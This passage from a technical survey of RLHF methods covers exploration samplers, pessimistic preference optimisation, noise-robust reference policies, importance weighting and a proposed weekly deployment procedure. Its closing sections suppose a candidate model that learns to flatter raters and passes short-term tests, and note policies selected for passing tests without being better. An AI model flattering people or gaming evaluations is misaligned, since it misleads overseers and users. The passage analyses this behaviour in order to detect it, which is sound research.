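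The main experiment also provides little evidence about seeking out uncertain responses, because its second sampler was the starting model, the variant for developers whose initial data are already diverse. The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. The two-policy method started from 25,000 comparisons and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, while offline DPO had all 77,000 from the start. The two-policy method scored 2.67 under the rater's reward against 2.15 for DPO, and won 67% of direct comparisons. This result supports collecting fresh comparisons, but a method that generated new responses and labelled them with a learned reward, without any new feedback from the rater, reached 2.59. Average response length also rose from 161 to 263 over the three rounds, which Xiong and colleagues say may explain part of the gain.

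### Judging only the final policy

When users never see the sampler, the right measure is *simple regret*, which counts only how far the final policy falls short of the best one. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning), a method designed to reduce simple regret. Each round goes as follows.

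1. Draw two reward functions, as in Thompson sampling. In tasks with several steps, also draw two plausible models of how the environment responds.
2. Compute the best policy for each draw.
3. Let each policy produce one response, and ask a rater which is better.
4. Update the probability of each reward function.

After the last round, the learner outputs the best policy for the most probable reward function. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already used two random draws per comparison.

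In the example of C, the learner can test C often without serving it often. After the two losses, a reward of $+1$ still has a probability of 12%, and $-1$ has 88%. With new draws for every pair, about 16% of comparisons then involve C, or eight in a batch of 50. A policy deployed at that point would use the most probable reward, $-1$, and would write C once in 7,300 responses.

Exact probabilities can't feasibly be computed for large models, so the practical version refits the reward twice per round on randomly thinned data, keeping each new comparison with probability 75% and each old one with probability 60%. It also adds random noise to the starting assumptions.

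PSPL also has an unusual model of the rater. The rater chooses according to

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(h\,\vartheta^\top(\psi(y)-\psi(y'))\big),\qquad \vartheta\sim N(\theta,\,I/\ell^2),$$

where $\theta$ describes the true reward, $\vartheta$ is the rater's own idea of it, $h$ measures how deliberately the rater chooses, and $\ell$ measures how much the rater knows. However many comparisons the rater makes, they reveal $\vartheta$ and leave $\theta$ uncertain by about $1/\ell$ in each direction. This gives biased feedback a place in the algorithm, which most of the methods above lack. But the model treats errors in either direction as equally likely, and flattery pushes raters in one.

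The regret bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ online rounds, with a factor that falls exponentially in the number of offline comparisons. This seems too strong because, taken literally, it means a few hundred offline comparisons could determine the best action in thousands of unrelated situations, which is more information than that many binary choices can carry. The lemma about rater error also measures mistakes against the rater's own score rather than the true reward.

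In two small control tasks, PSPL had lower simple regret than dueling posterior sampling and an optimistic method, although the optimistic method received none of the offline data. PSPL also produced images with higher final rewards than dueling posterior sampling. The experiments did not include a language model. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that pure exploration suits RLHF because developers collect preferences in batches, with little interaction while the policy trains. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) selects the prompts as well as the responses.

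### Exploring optimistically and deploying cautiously

A sampler can treat uncertainty optimistically while the deployed policy treats it pessimistically, even when both use the same data. Suppose a new response has won 14 of 20 comparisons with the old one, so its estimated reward gap is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.49. An optimistic sampler adds two standard errors, scores the new response at 1.82, and collects more comparisons. A pessimistic policy subtracts two, which gives $-0.13$, so it keeps the old response. After 280 wins in 400, the pessimistic score is 0.63 and the policy switches to the new response.

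Xiong and colleagues prove that a pessimistic policy of this kind is, with high probability, at least as good as the reference policy, however badly the data cover other responses. This guarantee is attractive for deployment, but it assumes a linear reward and measures quality by $s$, not $U$. For neural networks, they describe a method by Coste and colleagues (2023) that trains five reward models and subtracts a multiple of the variance between them.

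Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, find a simpler form that needs no estimate of uncertainty. Their learner picks the reward function

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\big\{\mathcal L(r)+\alpha\big(J^*(r)-\mathbb E_{\mu}[r]\big)\big\},$$

where $\mu$ is a baseline distribution of responses. Apart from the baseline, this is the optimistic objective with the sign of $\alpha$ reversed: among rewards that fit the data well, choose one under which even the best policy looks poor. The algebra behind XPO then applies again. The second term becomes an average log-probability, and with the preferred responses as the baseline, the loss is

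$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\pi)=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(y_i^+),$$

with $\alpha$ absorbing the constants. RPO stands for regularised preference optimisation. XPO pushes probability away from familiar responses, and RPO pulls it towards them. The extra term is the loss that developers already use to fine-tune models on example answers.

Suppose C is poor but wins its first two comparisons by luck. Ordinary fitting gives C the highest reward allowed, and the policy writes C 75% of the time. The cautious learner, with $\alpha=10$ and the reference policy as baseline, gives C a reward of 0.35 and writes it 10% of the time. This caution is a drawback when C is good, because the policy still writes C only 49% of the time after C has won 73 of 100 comparisons.

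The guarantee covers any comparison policy whose responses are well represented in the data, and the learner's shortfall against that policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A cautious learner therefore can't recommend a good response that nobody has compared, and it depends on another policy to find one.

In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, RPO won 56% and 54% of comparisons with DPO. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is up to 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. These gains are modest, and both models learned from fixed datasets. Liu and colleagues leave combining RPO with exploratory data collection to future work, so these results don't show how well a cautious policy works alongside an optimistic sampler.

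### Slowing and anchoring the policy

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest way to limit how far noisy preferences move the policy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 in the opening example reduces the effect of a one-standard-error mistake from a factor of 9.5 to 1.6, but it also reduces the effect of the true preference from 2.7 to 1.2. The true gap remains 0.45 standard errors, so the learner is no better at telling which response is preferred. Increasing the batch from 20 to 400 labels raises the gap to 2.0 standard errors, but the learner has to wait for the labels.

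Refreshing the reference policy has the opposite effect. Suppose the learner gets 20 new labels on the pair in each of three rounds. If it pools all 60 and keeps the original reference, one standard error of noise multiplies the odds by 3.7. If it fits each round separately and starts from the latest policy, the three updates accumulate, and one standard error multiplies the odds by 49. The true preference accumulates too, so a wrong ranking is no more likely, but when one occurs it is much more extreme and harder to correct later.

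Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, study how label noise passes into the next reference. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds of iterative DPO, with a reward model as the rater, and swapped the winner and loser in a random share of pairs. The usual version takes the last policy as the next reference. TPMM-DPO averages the parameters of all the policies so far,

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}=\sum_i a_i\,\theta^{(i)},\qquad a_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i a_i=1,$$

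and learns the weights $a_i$ from preference data. An entropy term stops one policy from taking all the weight. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, in percent, for rounds 1, 2 and 3.

| Labels swapped | What a 73% preference becomes | Iterative DPO | TPMM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 68% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
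| 30% | 59% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |
| 70% | 41% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

With 10% or 30% of labels swapped, iterative DPO got worse in the third round, while TPMM-DPO kept improving. The declines are only about two points, which is small for a test set of 1,000 prompts, but TPMM-DPO leads by nearly nine points at 10%. In the last row, 70% of labels are swapped, so the data consistently favour the worse response and a learner that follows them should decline. Both methods do, though TPMM-DPO declines less.

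The merged reference also improved results by 6.9 points when no labels were swapped, so it does more than filter noise. In the third round at 10% noise, a plain average of past policies reached 63.7%, compared with 68.4% for learned weights. The reported comparisons don't include a fixed reference, which is the obvious alternative and requires the least computation.

### Reusing old comparisons with importance weights

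A learner can also refit the reward for its current policy without collecting anything new. *Importance weighting* gives each old comparison more weight if the current policy would often write both of its responses. If $\pi_1$ wrote the pair and the current policy is $\pi_t$, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_t(y^+)\,\pi_t(y^-)}{\pi_1(y^+)\,\pi_1(y^-)}.$$

With these weights, the expected loss on the old data equals the expected loss on fresh pairs from $\pi_t$. The raters' win probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel if preferences have not changed, but not otherwise. The learner therefore needs importance weights to correct for a changing policy and discounting to correct for changing raters.

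The correction matters most when the reward model is too simple. In the earlier example, raters prefer medium answers to both brief and long ones, and the reward model can only score length. If the current policy writes only medium and long answers, the weighted fit uses only those pairs and correctly ranks medium first. It also wrongly predicts that brief answers would be better still. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) therefore replaces the KL reference with the latest policy at each refit, to keep the next policy where the new reward is accurate.

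Large weights reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the first policy wrote C 2% of the time and the current one writes it 75% of the time. By the standard formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, 10,000 old comparisons then have an effective sample size of about 12. The paper's error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight. For long texts, the ratios between the two policies' probabilities are far more extreme.

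Ackermann and colleagues reduce the variance by raising the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their language-model runs, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also mix the two distributions in the denominator, which caps the raw ratio at 10. Over three seeds on a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with their method, with no new labels. The correction that remains after these changes to the weights is so small that it's hard to credit it with this improvement.

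A single-seed ablation suggests that about two thirds of the gain over PPO came from refreshing the reference, not from the correction. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with a refreshed reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The remaining gain is no larger than the spread between runs with different exponents, which won 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend. The ablation did not include a refit with equal weights, which would isolate the effect of the correction. A toy problem with two-dimensional actions and unflattened weights is better evidence for the principle, because the policy came close to the optimum after three refits while ordinary PPO stalled.

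The benefit of refreshing is consistent with the noise calculation above. A refreshed reference gives the policy more freedom, which helps if the reward is mostly right and the original penalty was too strict. But refitting every 100,000 training samples worked better than refitting every 50,000 or 25,000, probably because PPO's estimate of expected reward needs time to recover after each change.

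### Who receives the exploratory responses?

In a live service, users bear the losses from exploration. If C is worse than A by 1 on the immediate measure, each user who receives C instead of A loses that much, and may lose much more if they act on bad advice. Showing both responses and letting the user choose reduces the loss to some extra reading, but only if the user can recognise the better one. Exploratory responses may also change what users like, and a comparison does not record that change.

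Using paid raters instead of users to explore makes exploration safer but the feedback more short-sighted. Xiong and colleagues describe weekly rounds in which developers put new models in front of crowdworkers to collect comparisons. A bad investment tip does little harm to crowdworkers because they don't invest money based on it, but this also means they never find out that the tip was bad.

Raters are also noisy. Xiong and colleagues put agreement between people at around 70%. If raters err independently, this implies each one departs from the majority view about 18% of the time.

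Simulated users let a developer try responses that would be irresponsible to show to people, but an optimistic sampler will tend to find the simulator's mistakes. Xiong and colleagues, Fu and Xue, and Ackermann and colleagues all used models instead of people to label their main comparisons, so their results provide little evidence about the downsides for users. Simulation seems most useful for screening out dangerous or pointless candidates before people read them.

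### A worked procedure

The following procedure illustrates one way to combine a separate sampler, discounted data, a capped bonus and delayed labels. It has not been tested as a whole, and the numbers are only examples to make the steps concrete.

1. Users receive only the deployed policy, which stays fixed. A separate *candidate* policy learns in weekly rounds.
2. Each week, the learner forms 2,000 pairs. The candidate writes one response in each. The opponent comes from the candidate again in 50% of pairs, from an explorer in 40% and from the original reference policy in 10%.
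3. The explorer draws 16 responses from the candidate at a high temperature and picks the one with the highest $r+\min(\text{bonus},\,0.5)$. The bonus is the one that grows back, with the discounted matrix $V_t$.
4. An automatic filter removes dangerous responses, and paid raters compare the rest.
5. The learner refits the reward with a discount of $\gamma=0.95$ per week, which leaves the equivalent of about 40,000 current comparisons. It trains the new candidate on the reward *minus* the uncertainty. The KL reference changes only when a new policy is deployed, so a rejected candidate passes nothing on through the reference.
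6. Raters compare the candidate with the deployed policy on 400 new prompts. The candidate needs at least 220 wins.
7. A hundred volunteers put a question of their own to both policies, act on the answer they choose, and compare the two again once they know the consequences. The candidate needs at least 50 wins.
8. If the candidate passes both tests, it replaces the deployed policy. If it fails the delayed test, the old policy stays and the delayed labels get a high weight in the next refit.

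The cap in step 3 keeps the explorer from choosing bad responses just because they have been neglected for a long time. Too strong a bonus also hurt DEPO in its ablation. However, the cap excludes any response that the model rates more than 0.5 below the leader's optimistic score. The draws from the reference policy can still supply such responses. If the reference policy produces C 2% of the time, its 200 weekly responses would include about four examples of C, assuming for simplicity that every prompt allows it.

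Suppose the candidate has learned to flatter. Raters prefer its answers 62% of the time, so it wins about 248 of the 400 comparisons in step 6 and passes almost every time. If people prefer the honest answer by 1 in log-odds in the long run, the candidate wins only about 27 of the 100 delayed comparisons and fails. Without the high weight in step 8, the next candidate would probably flatter too.

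The tests are less reliable for small differences. A candidate that truly wins 55% of both kinds of comparison passes both tests only about 45% of the time. A candidate that is slightly worse in the long run, winning 47.5% of delayed comparisons, still passes the delayed test about a third of the time. More volunteers would make the tests more reliable but would also expose more people to an unproven policy.

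Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. A candidate no better than the deployed policy has a 2.6% chance of passing step 6, so a year of weekly attempts with such candidates would more likely than not produce at least one pass. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until something passes is also selecting for policies that pass without being better. Using new prompts and new volunteers for each attempt prevents the candidate from fitting particular test cases, but it doesn't remove this selection. A developer could raise the thresholds after each failed attempt, or make fewer attempts.
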